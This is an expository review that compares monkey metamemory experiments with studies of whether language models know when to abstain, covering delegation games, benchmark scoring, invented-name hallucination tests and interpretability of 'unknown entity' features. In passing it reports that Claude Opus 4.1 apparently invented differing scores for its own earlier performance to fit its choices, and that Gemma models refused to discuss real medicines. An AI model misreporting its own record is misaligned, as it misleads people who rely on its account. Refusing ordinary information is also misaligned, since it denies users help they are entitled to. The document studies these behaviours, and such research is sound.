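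The teammate's accuracy plays the same role as the monkey's guaranteed pellet. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%. A model has been trained on a lot of text about which questions people find hard, so it could imitate the doubt a person would feel. Ackerman hoped the teammate would also discourage this, because its record shows someone else finding different questions hard.

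He tested that hope with a simpler game in which the model could either pass or answer, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. The results were broadly similar, but in the simpler game the models' choices followed their own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer more closely than in the Delegate Game.

### What the choices followed

Ackerman used a partial correlation to measure how closely each model's choices to answer tracked whether its forced answers were correct. This method removes the part of each that surface features of the question can predict, then correlates what is left. The surface features included the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, human ratings of its difficulty. For some models, he also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people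 would know the answer.

Many models still showed a significant correlation, and newer models tended to do better. The highest correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3, where 1 would mean that the model delegated exactly the questions it had got wrong. Few models had a significant correlation on all four sets.

The correlation can be low because a model's choices don't depend on its uncertainty or because its uncertainty predicts its errors poorly. To separate the two, Ackerman calculated entropy from the probabilities that some models provide for each possible answer. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The partial correlation between entropy on the forced test and delegating in the game was nearly 0.5 at its highest, and it was significant on both multiple-choice sets for most of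 the models he could test this way.

The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. Even a model that delegated strictly by them would therefore have delegated some questions it could answer and kept some it couldn't. Models in reasoning mode did worse on the entropy measure, but they had usually settled on one answer with near certainty, which left little variation in entropy to correlate with anything.

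Surface features often predicted whether a model delegated a question at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and some misled it. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegating were associated with higher accuracy on the forced test. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

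Some models also tended to favor answering or delegating in general. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more often than their accuracy justified, and some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Grok 3 tended to delegate. It handed one question to a teammate that had got 5 out of 50 right, and wrote that its own answer would have been "Fenerbahçe Grundig". It had given the same answer on the forced test with a probability of 62%. If that probability was roughly accurate, Grok 3 was much more likely to earn the point by answering, so its choice was like that of a monkey that takes the pellet when it remembers the picture.

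Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices unprompted. It gave its score on the 50 earlier questions as 11 in one reply and 32 in another, though nobody had told it the score. Ackerman suspects that it adjusted the number to fit the choice it was about to make.

### The choice on its own

In the main game, the model's next word could be either an answer or the letter that meant "delegate", so a strongly favored answer could have made the letter less likely. Hampton avoided this response competition by offering the choice before the test.

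Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first output only its decision, and saw the question again and answered it only if it had chosen to. The models he tried had done well in the main game. Most of them still delegated more often when their forced answers had been uncertain, but the effect was weaker. He thinks the awkward instructions may have confused them, so response competition need not explain the whole drop. This version is closer to Hampton's design, but the model still sees the question while deciding.

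### Why the team rarely did better

A model that uses its uncertainty well should help the team do better than either member would alone. Only one of the 17 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did this. Its team scored higher than the better member alone by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its better member.

This standard is demanding, as the formula for the team's accuracy shows. Let a be the share of questions the model answers, C its accuracy on those, D the accuracy it would have had on the rest, and t the teammate's accuracy, which we can assume is the same on every question. The team's accuracy is a × C + (1 − a) × t. The team does better than the model alone only if t is above D, and better than the teammate alone only if t is below C.

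Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions, gets half of those right, and would have got a quarter of the others right. Alone, it would score 40% if it had to answer every question. If it delegates the others to a teammate that is right 40% of the time, the team scores 46%. With a teammate that is right 55% of the time, the team scores 52%, which is less than the 55% it would score if the model delegated everything. In both cases, the model's choices separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, and its chosen accuracy is 10 points higher than its forced accuracy. A model can therefore do better on the questions it chooses to answer, as the monkeys did, and still fail to help its team.

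### Accuracy lift

Two earlier reports on the game used a measure much closer to the monkey comparison. This measure, which Ackerman called accuracy lift, is the model's accuracy on the questions it answered in the game minus its accuracy on the whole set when it had to answer every question.

In the first report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, six of nine models showed a significant lift on GPQA, typically of about 25 percentage points. That is larger than the average gap for Templer's monkeys with the cups, but the size of the lift depends heavily on how often the models delegated. They all scored below 50% on the forced test, and guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. A model could therefore gain 25 points only by delegating more than half of the questions, unless it did worse than guessing on those it delegated or answered better in the game than on the forced test.

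On SimpleQA, the same models scored little or no higher on the questions they chose to answer. They did better after Ackerman told them which of their earlier answers had been right, but their explanations for their choices repeatedly cited this record, which an outside observer could also have used.

He tested that possibility on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the same record, including the marks, and asking whether the test-taker was likely to get each new question right. Gemini had no access to Claude's internals, yet its answers helped to predict which questions Claude delegated. Claude's own results on the forced test still helped to predict delegation after he controlled for Gemini's answers and the other surface cues.

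The second report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, covered 11 models and all four question sets.

| | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 8 of 11 models showed a lift | Much less success than with multiple choice |
| Factual questions | Several models that had failed with short answers succeeded | 2 of 11 models showed a lift |

Seeing the possible answers seems to help. Ackerman suggested in the first report that seeing the right answer in the list might produce something like a feeling of familiarity. Brown and colleagues gave a similar account of their monkeys, which gained more from choosing when they could see the test images.

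But the lift depends on more than how well a model judges its memory. When Ackerman instead correlated each model's choices with whether its forced answers were correct, most models had a significant correlation on all four sets, and the formats differed much less. The highest correlation, which is the same quantity as phi, was 0.32. These correlations include any effect of the surface cues.

One reason for the discrepancy is that models change their answers. In the later paper, the answers they gave in the game differed from their forced answers nearly 30% of the time, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to change. The lift therefore adds together two separate quantities:

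accuracy lift = (1 − a) × (C − D) + net change

Here C and D are both based on the forced answers, and the net change is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions the model answered in the game. For example, suppose a model gets 200 of 500 questions right when forced. In the game it answers 300, including 150 of those 200, and delegates the rest. Its forced answers were right on 50% of the questions it kept and 40% of all the questions, so its choices add 10 points. If 15 of its wrong answers then become right and 45 of its right answers become wrong, the net change is −10 points and its lift is zero. A monkey can't produce this result, because it takes each test only once.

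Ackerman found that models were especially likely to change right answers to wrong ones on the short factual questions. An unsure model that switches to another of four options may still be right by chance, but a new guess at a date or a name is almost always wrong. He attributes DeepSeek's lack of lift on SimpleQA to such changes, and GPT-4o's to overconfidence.

He also blames underconfidence, or delegating too much, for the poor results of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, but this explanation is weaker. Delegating extra questions at random wouldn't lower a model's expected accuracy on the rest, and delegating the questions it was most likely to get wrong would raise it. Too much delegating could still make a lift hard to detect, because a score based on a handful of answers is very uncertain.

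### Why guessing usually pays

Unlike the game, most tests of language models give them no reason to pass on questions they don't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A pass scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which has about one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than a pass.

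The break-even point is therefore zero, as it would be for a monkey that got no pellet for declining. Under these rules, even a model that could perfectly predict which of its answers would be correct should answer every question.

Unlike a monkey earning pellets, a language model receives no reward while it takes a benchmark test. Benchmarks influence its behavior beforehand, because developers train and select models that score well. Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models in a permanent "test-taking" mode. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

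Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would cost t / (1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for 0.9 it is 9. (For 0.75 it should be 3, although the paper prints 2.)

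With a threshold of 0.5, a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and an error scores −1. Adding one point to each score gives 2, 1 and 0, the number of pellets Templer and colleagues gave their monkeys for the same outcomes.

Rewarding "I don't know" during training also changes how often models say it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this reward controlled the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. How often a model declines to answer therefore depends partly on the reward its developer chooses.

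Stating the stakes in the instructions may not be enough to make a model decline. One of Cacioli's tasks came close to the monkeys' arrangement. Before answering, a model could choose to answer directly for full credit if right and nothing if wrong, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both answered directly on 98.6% of the 72 questions, while DeepSeek R1 declined 98.6% of them. R1 scored 0.253, about what it would have earned by declining every question.

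Cacioli concludes that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers without regulating what they do, because both were good at withdrawing their errors afterwards on his other tasks. The rewards could also explain their choices. The models scored 0.91 and 0.84 on the task, so they must have been right on most questions, and declining was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was below 25%. Even if Sonnet had known exactly which questions it would miss, declining them would have raised its score by only about 2 points out of 100. The task was probably too easy to show whether these models could choose well.

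### Accuracy on attempted questions

SimpleQA's scoring makes more allowance for declining to answer. It counts questions a model doesn't attempt separately from those it gets wrong, and reports "correct given attempted", the share of attempted questions the model got right. This is accuracy on chosen tests, C in the formula, and by itself it can't show whether the model chose well.

Two models can get identical SimpleQA scores even if only one of them tends to skip the questions it doesn't know. Suppose each model attempts 60% of the questions and gets half of those right, so both are 50% correct given attempted. The first skips questions at random and would have got half of the skipped ones right too. The second skips questions it doesn't know and would have got only 10% of them right. If forced to answer everything, the first would score 50% and the second 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.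 The gap between chosen and forced accuracy is therefore zero for the first model and 16 points for the second.

If a new version of a model scores 60% correct given attempted, up from 50%, it may have learned more facts, become better at recognising which ones it knows, or just become more reluctant to answer. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by running the same questions again with an instruction to answer every one.

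### More recent models, asked both ways

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gave six models both versions of the test, using hard questions from eight domains, including mathematics, coding and science. The models first had to answer every question. They could then skip questions, either with no further instruction or after reflecting on their confidence, their ability and the effort each question would take.

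| Model | Forced | Free to skip | Gap (points) | Free to skip, after reflecting | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 6.3 | 45.8% | 7.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 4.0 | 41.5% | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 6.2 | 53.4% | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 0.1 | 53.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7% | 29.0% | 1.3 | 29.3% | 1.6 |
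| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 0.8 | 29.3% | 2.7 |

All six models scored higher on the questions they chose to answer, but without reflecting, three of them gained so little that the difference could be due to chance. The other three gained 4 to 6 points, close to the 6 to 8 points that Nasrini and colleagues' monkeys gained. The comparison is loose because the monkeys had practiced declining tests for a long time.

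The models probably skipped few questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report an F1 score for skipping, which combines the share of skipped questions that a model would have got wrong with the share of its errors that it avoided by skipping. If the models would have answered the skipped questions as they did when forced to answer, the two sets of figures imply that GPT 5.2 mini skipped about 16% of the questions and would have got about 5% of those right. Gemini 3.0 Flash skipped about 2%. On this estimate, GPT would have missed nearly all the questions it skipped, so its gap is small mainly because it skipped so few.

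This gap doesn't show that the model consulted its own knowledge. The questions came from very different fields, and a model that skipped the kinds of question most models find hard would also produce a gap.

Reflecting seems to have done more than improve the choice of questions. To rise from 38.2% to 53.4% by skipping alone, DeepSeek V3.2 would have had to skip at least 28% of the questions, and its F1 score would have been at least 0.63, but the reported score is 0.479. Either DeepSeek also answered better after reflecting, or the published figures are averages over tasks that don't combine in this way. Its 15-point gap therefore can't be attributed to choosing alone, because, as with accuracy lift, the answers in the two conditions may differ.

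Gemini 3.0 Flash showed almost no gap, although the ratings it gave itself before answering helped to predict which questions it would get right. Reflecting on effort and ability made these ratings more informative, but the model still answered nearly everything.

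## Are made-up names a fair counterpart of the trial with no sample?

When we ask a language model where a minor politician was born, we have to guess whether its training text ever mentioned the birthplace. If we invent the politician, no training text can contain his birthplace, so the model has nothing to recall, like a monkey on one of Hampton's no-sample trials. The monkeys declined those tests more often than ordinary ones, and a model that monitors its memory should likewise decline to answer.

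Made-up names also make scoring simple. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) counts any information a model gives about an invented thing as an error, so it needs no list of correct answers. But with no correct answers to give, accuracy on chosen tests is meaningless, and nobody can calculate a chosen-forced gap. That leaves only Hampton's other prediction to test, that the subject declines more often when it has no memory. Testing it also requires measuring how often the model declines questions about real things, because a model that refused every question would make no errors on invented ones.

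### How often models answer anyway

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, made two sets of invented things to test for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. For one set, they recombined words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing names such as Penapis lusitanica for an animal, and checked the results against databases of real names. For the other, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and used a search engine to discard any that existed. Because models often recognise that their own inventions do not exist, two models supplied the ideas and a third combined them.

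Bang and colleagues asked 13 models to describe these things, and another model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real. In a separate part of the benchmark, they asked the same models short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. The table shows both results for six of the models.

| Model | Did not accept the invented thing as real | Declined the Wikipedia question | Difference (points, from unrounded rates) |
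|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 54 |
| Mistral Nemo | 17% | 1% | 15 |

Llama 3.1 8B declined nearly as many questions about real things as about invented ones, although it is one of the best models here when judged on the invented things alone. GPT-4o accepted 42% of the invented things but still treated them very differently from real ones.

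The Wikipedia questions are an imperfect control, though. Bang and colleagues call the refusals false because they assume that a model trained on Wikipedia should have the answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 9% of all the questions correctly, and about half of those it attempted, so it may well have been right to decline many of the others. A better control would use only questions that the model answers correctly when forced to answer.

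Every model accepted more of the recombined names than of the invented businesses, events and products (66% versus 19% for GPT-4o). A model has no memory of either kind, so something else must explain the difference. One possibility is that a Latin name gives the model material for an answer. "Lusitanica", for example, means Portuguese. A Claude model described the invented plant Koponeniella brandegeei as a flowering plant native to Mexico, and botanists named a number of real Mexican plants after T. S. Brandegee, who collected there. Whether or not the model made that connection, a reply can sound informed even when all its information comes from the name.

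Jung and Gonen's benchmark is larger and more recent, with more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. They recombined parts of real names into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference named "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept a name only if it never appeared in a collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Then they asked whether each thing exists, what it means, when it began or took place, and where. They tested 21 models, the newest from 2025. The table shows how often five of these models failed to abstain on a subset of about a thousand invented events, works and places.

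| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

A model has no memory of a made-up name, whichever question comes with it. If memory strength alone decided whether a model answers, the model would abstain equally often on all four questions. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, nearly always recognised an invented event as invented when asked directly, but it accepted the premise of most questions about where the event took place. Jung and Gonen attribute this to the question presupposing that the event happened. Hampton's monkeys saw the same two symbols every time, so they faced no such pressure.

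Asking a model whether a made-up festival exists raises a different problem, because "There is no such festival" is a claim about the world. A model that had checked nothing but its memory could say only that it doesn't know of one. Scoring both replies as abstention rewards a model that denies something exists because it has no memory of it, and that model would also deny that obscure real things exist.

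Larger models were not reliably better at abstaining. In the Qwen 3 family, abstention improved up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), then got worse at 32 billion. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters answered more of the questions about invented entities than the version with 8 billion.

The leading models of 2026 seem to do much better on invented people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognise real people, included fictional researchers, company founders and medal winners to find the score that guessing alone would earn, which was essentially zero. It reports that the frontier models almost never claimed to recognise the invented people, and that most of the remaining errors came from smaller open models. Fictional research papers scored slightly higher, at 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the topic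 and the venue.

Experimenters also have to switch off web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain correctly after a search returns nothing, but an onlooker who saw the same search results could also have known to abstain.

### What happens inside a model when it meets a strange name

In language models, researchers can also look for an internal signal that a memory is missing, which monkey experiments can only infer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of thing.

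Researchers first sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by what each model could recall. A player counted as known if the model got at least two facts about him right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four categories, some of the models' internal features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to the made-up player "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models were trained, as one would expect if these features register unfamiliarity.

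To find out whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 100 unknown names:

- When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the model refused nearly every question. It even refused one about a well-known basketball player.
- When they stopped the model from using that feature at all, refusals fell sharply.
- When they strengthened the feature for known names, refusals fell slightly, and the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

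The effects were similar but weaker in the other two models. Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. When the model recalls a fact, certain components attend to the name and copy information from it. These components attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the feature for unknown names made them attend less even to known ones.

The features came from the version of Gemma trained only to continue text, before chat training. Chat training then taught the model to refuse some questions, and seems to have connected refusal to these existing features. But the features had little effect on what the model said about itself. When asked whether it was sure that it knew an unknown name, Gemma leaned towards "yes", and strengthening the features shifted its answer only slightly.

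*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Haiku simply continued a text about a Michael Batkin, it wrote that he played pickleball. When it answered as a chatbot, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of him.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default in any conversation with a user and are strengthened by features for unfamiliar names. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress them, and Haiku says "basketball". Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

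Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that did work required large changes to the features. The researchers conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Haiku declines unless something overrides its default refusal, which resembles the response-strength model of the monkeys' choices. In that model, however, the overriding trace is a memory of the picture that the monkey will have to find, whereas recognising the name can be enough to override Haiku's refusal.

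### A familiar name without the fact

Haiku goes wrong when it recognises a person but lacks the answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not name one with confidence. The Transformer Circuits Thread study found that Karpathy's name weakly activated the features for known people and known answers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

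A monkey that could remember that a picture had appeared, but not which one, would decline every no-sample test but take ordinary tests that it would fail. Haiku made this kind of error with Karpathy. A test with made-up names cannot detect the error, because a made-up name is never familiar. In monkeys, comparing accuracy on chosen and forced ordinary tests can detect it.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured how far a model's familiarity with a name can differ from its factual knowledge about it. He asked four Polish models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category contained 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity distinguished the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least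 0.99 in every model. It used activity from the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

The smallest model could do this as well as the largest, yet it knew far less about the famous athletes. Each model answered five times per athlete. Under a lenient standard that tolerated omissions, the smallest model got all five answers right for 6 of the 42 athletes and the largest for 33. Under a stricter standard, which also failed answers cut off by the length limit, the counts were 0 and 19. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports a similar gap in another small model, Gemma 2 2B, which confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic.

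The Polish models almost never abstained, refusing twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Their answers alone would suggest that they could not tell when they had no memory, although the information was present inside them. The question asked only for a one-sentence answer and did not offer a way to decline. As with a monkey that never declines a test, their choices reveal nothing about whether they monitor their memory. A classifier's success shows only that an outside observer can extract the information from the model's activity. Ferrando and colleagues' interventions are better evidence that a model uses such information.

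### What else could make a model abstain

An odd name is a public cue, since even someone who knew no geography might advise a model to decline a question about a country called Karvistan. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separates invented names that sound invented, such as Karvistan, from plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. Because odd names are a public cue, the study also includes questions about real countries that a model might mistake for invented ones, such as Vanuatu, and about real countries whose capitals are little known, such as Nauru. A model that judges names by their sound should wrongly decline the question about Vanuatu.

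The way researchers choose their items can make this problem worse. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) began with 156 real, fictional and made-up entities and dropped five, four of them made up, because Llama 3.3 70B could not classify them correctly. This makes sense for a study measuring changes in what a model believes. But anyone who reused the list to test whether models recognise made-up names would be leaving out names that one model is known to misclassify, which is like leaving out the no-sample trials on which a monkey took the test.

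Models also abstain because of their training. Ferrando and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 explicitly trained these models to decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer. Hampton's no-sample trials were most informative while they were new to the monkeys. A chatbot that has seen many questions about unknown people in training is like a monkey with long practice at no-sample trials. Bang and colleagues generate fresh names for every test, which stops a model from memorising the items but does not make the type of question new.

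Such training can also make a model refuse for reasons unrelated to the name. Gemma models refused to say anything about the invented medicines in Bang and colleagues' test, but they also refuse to give information about real medicines, so these refusals are not good evidence of monitoring.

The missing sample in Hampton's experiment was a visible cue too, so his case also relied on the monkeys' other results. A test with made-up names needs similar support, preferably from conditions in which the model can't use the name or the wording of the question to work out whether it has the answer.

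### Three tighter designs

Each design in the table compares trials where the memory is present with trials where it is absent, instead of using an invented name.

| Design | Memory present | Memory absent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched names | Real but obscure name | Invented name in the same style | Nobody can be sure what a model learned about an obscure name |
| Shown or withheld passage | Passage with the answer in the prompt | Same question without the answer in the prompt | The model can see whether the answer is there |
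| Taught facts | Invented fact added by extra training | Similar invented fact left out of that training | The training may change how the model treats invented things in general |

### Matching invented names with obscure real ones

A good match requires invented names that look like real ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates them from statistics on which letters follow which in the real names of each domain, such as cities or drugs. It then removes any that match an entry in a database of real names or an ordinary English word. It does not use obscure real names, because nobody can establish whether a model's training text contained them. It describes the invented names as unfamiliar by design, but does not claim to prove that they were absent from the training text.

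If a model remembers nothing about either an obscure real athlete or an invented one, it should abstain equally often on both. If it abstains much more often on the invented one, it is probably reacting to the name. Jung and Gonen ran a version of this comparison with real things that appeared at most 15 times in their text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented things correlated strongly with the rate on rare real things (0.76) and much less with the rate on common ones (0.32).

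Jung and Gonen conclude that invented things can stand in for rare ones. This supports the idea that abstention follows unfamiliarity, but less strongly than the correlation suggests. A generally cautious model will abstain more on both kinds, which is enough to produce a correlation between the two abstention rates. That correlation could also be high even if every model abstained 20 percentage points more often on the invented things.

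Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate the names. To the raters, the invented terms seemed as plausible and specific as rare real ones. The invented entities also seemed plausible but significantly less specific, so they still carried a cue that they were made up. One of the tested models, OLMo-7B, is a particularly good subject because its developers trained it on the text collection that Jung and Gonen searched. A name with no matches was therefore missing from that model's training text, at least in the exact form they searched for.

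Brzezinka's three groups of names allow a similar check inside the Polish models. His measures of how widely activity spreads across a layer of the model separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or more. Invented strings of letters can't explain this, because all these names were real. But the measures also separated obscure real athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, which they should not do if they registered only familiarity. The classifier reached 0.82 to 0.91. Some of this separation may come from the models faintly remembering the obscure athletes, and some from the form of the names. Brzezinka therefore treats the 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much the form of a name contributes.

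He could not run the comparison on behaviour because the models hardly ever declined. Together, the two studies suggest that the oddness of an invented name is only a small part of what models respond to, but neither isolates its effect on the models' choices to abstain.

### Showing or withholding a passage

An experimenter can also supply the fact in the prompt. The model reads a passage saying where an invented politician was born, then answers a question about his birthplace. In another conversation, it gets the same question without the passage. The name and the question are the same in both, so neither can be the cue.

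This arrangement copies the monkey's trial quite literally, because the model either sees the sample or doesn't. It also copies the weakness of the no-sample trial, since anyone looking at the prompt can tell whether the passage is there. The passage also stays in the prompt during the test, so the model is like a monkey that takes the test with the sample still on the screen. The result therefore shows how well the model reads, but little about how well it monitors its memory.

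Researchers can hide the cue better by keeping the passage and removing only the answer. FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark that Bang and colleagues summarise, contains passages of this kind, adapted from existing sets of questions. The right response is to say that the answer is unknown, but models frequently gave wrong answers with undue confidence. The passage was all they needed to tell that the answer was missing, and they often didn't notice. Some of the errors may come from facts the models had learned in training. Using passages about invented people would rule this out.

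### Teaching a model half of the facts

The design closest to Hampton's no-sample trial would use fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected texts. The experimenter would invent 400 people, pick 200 at random, and train the model on their biographies. Because the choice is random, a name gives no clue to whether the model was trained on that person's biography. The experimenter would then ask where each of the 400 people was born and let the model decline to answer.

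The gap between chosen and forced accuracy becomes measurable again because the model could have learned the answers to half of the questions. Suppose that, when forced to answer, the model gets 80% of the taught birthplaces right and guesses 2% of the untaught ones correctly, so its forced accuracy is 41%. If it declines every untaught question and answers every taught one, its chosen accuracy is 80% and the gap is 39 points. The experimenter could also produce stronger and weaker memories by repeating some biographies more often than others, as Hampton did by changing the delay.

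A third group would address the Karpathy problem. The training text would give these people's professions and home towns but not their birthplaces. When asked for their birthplaces, a model that relies on recognising the name would answer as readily as it does for the fully taught group, while a model that checks whether it knows the particular fact would abstain.

Parts of this experiment have been done. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) teaches a model invented facts in varying numbers of paraphrases, including none. It labels the facts with too few paraphrases as unfamiliar and trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about them. The unfamiliar facts must be invented because the model might have learned a real fact in its original training. But the method teaches models to abstain, so a model that then abstains on those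 facts is repeating what it was trained to say. Testing whether it had learned to consult its memory would require a new set of invented people. The model would be taught facts about half of them, and none would be used in the abstention training.

*It's All Training* (2026) controls the original training instead, by training a model only on generated text. The text was generated from a set of source passages, so the researchers knew which real entities the sources covered. The model abstained on 20% of the entities in those passages and on 67% of 600 others. This 47-point difference is the clearest evidence here that a model's abstentions can reflect what its training text contained. OLMoE, which has a different training history, abstained on only 7% of the same 600.

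The two groups were not cleanly separated. Of the 600 titles the researchers held out, 298 still occurred in the training text, half of them at least 114 times. Searching for alternative titles left only 240 that never occurred. The entities were also real, so a model could make informed guesses about them. When this model answered about held-out entities, 62% of the claims that the researchers could confirm or refute were correct. Real entities in the source passages may also differ from the others in fame or subject, and assigning entities to the groups by coin toss would remove that possibility.

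Teaching a model invented facts can itself distort the result. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how strongly a model separated real things from invented ones. The score was the average probability that the model called a real thing real, minus the average probability that it called an invented thing real. The original model scored 0.938. After training on confident documents about things that don't exist, it scored 0.620. Its confidence in real things hardly changed, so the drop came from accepting invented things. The published figures imply that the probability of calling an invented thing real rose from about 0.01 to about a third. A model conditioned to take its false facts from the prompt scored 0.842.

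This side effect would make the model more likely to treat both the taught and the untaught people as real, and so to answer questions about the untaught ones. A small difference in abstention between the groups might then reflect damage from the training. The experimenter could check by asking the model about the same 400 people before the training and about some newly invented people afterwards.

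## When a model declines, is it reading its own knowledge or the question?

A model that declines to say who came third in a provincial cycling race in 1931 may have found nothing in its memory, or it may have learned that hardly anyone knows such things. Hampton proposed a standard for people and animals that separates these cases. If an onlooker could predict the subject's declines as well as the subject can, a public cue, such as how obscure the question looks, is enough to explain them. In one of his examples, a student spends most of her study time on the longest chapters. This is sensible, but anyone who leafed through the textbook could have made the same plan.

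With a language model, an experimenter can use a second model as a real onlooker, either by giving it the same question or by training it on the first model's record. Ackerman took a step in this direction by controlling for surface cues, and a modest link remained between the questions a model delegated and the ones it would have got wrong.

### The same questions with and without a way out

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's abstentions follow its confidence. They turned questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options: the right answer, a similar wrong answer, a less similar one and an unrelated one. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, the options were the winner, two other people and "Golden Gate".

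Four models first answered 1,000 of these questions with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the option it picked. They used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. They measured confidence without an option to abstain because that option would take up some of the probability, so the measurement would already include the decision it was meant to predict.

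The models then saw the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The instructions said that some questions might have no correct option, and told the models to abstain if they saw no clearly correct one. In fact, every question had a correct option.

| Model | Forced answers correct | Abstained | Chosen answers correct | Gap (points) | Estimated accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
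| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 5.4 | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 2.0 | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 9.0 | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 5.6 | 59% |

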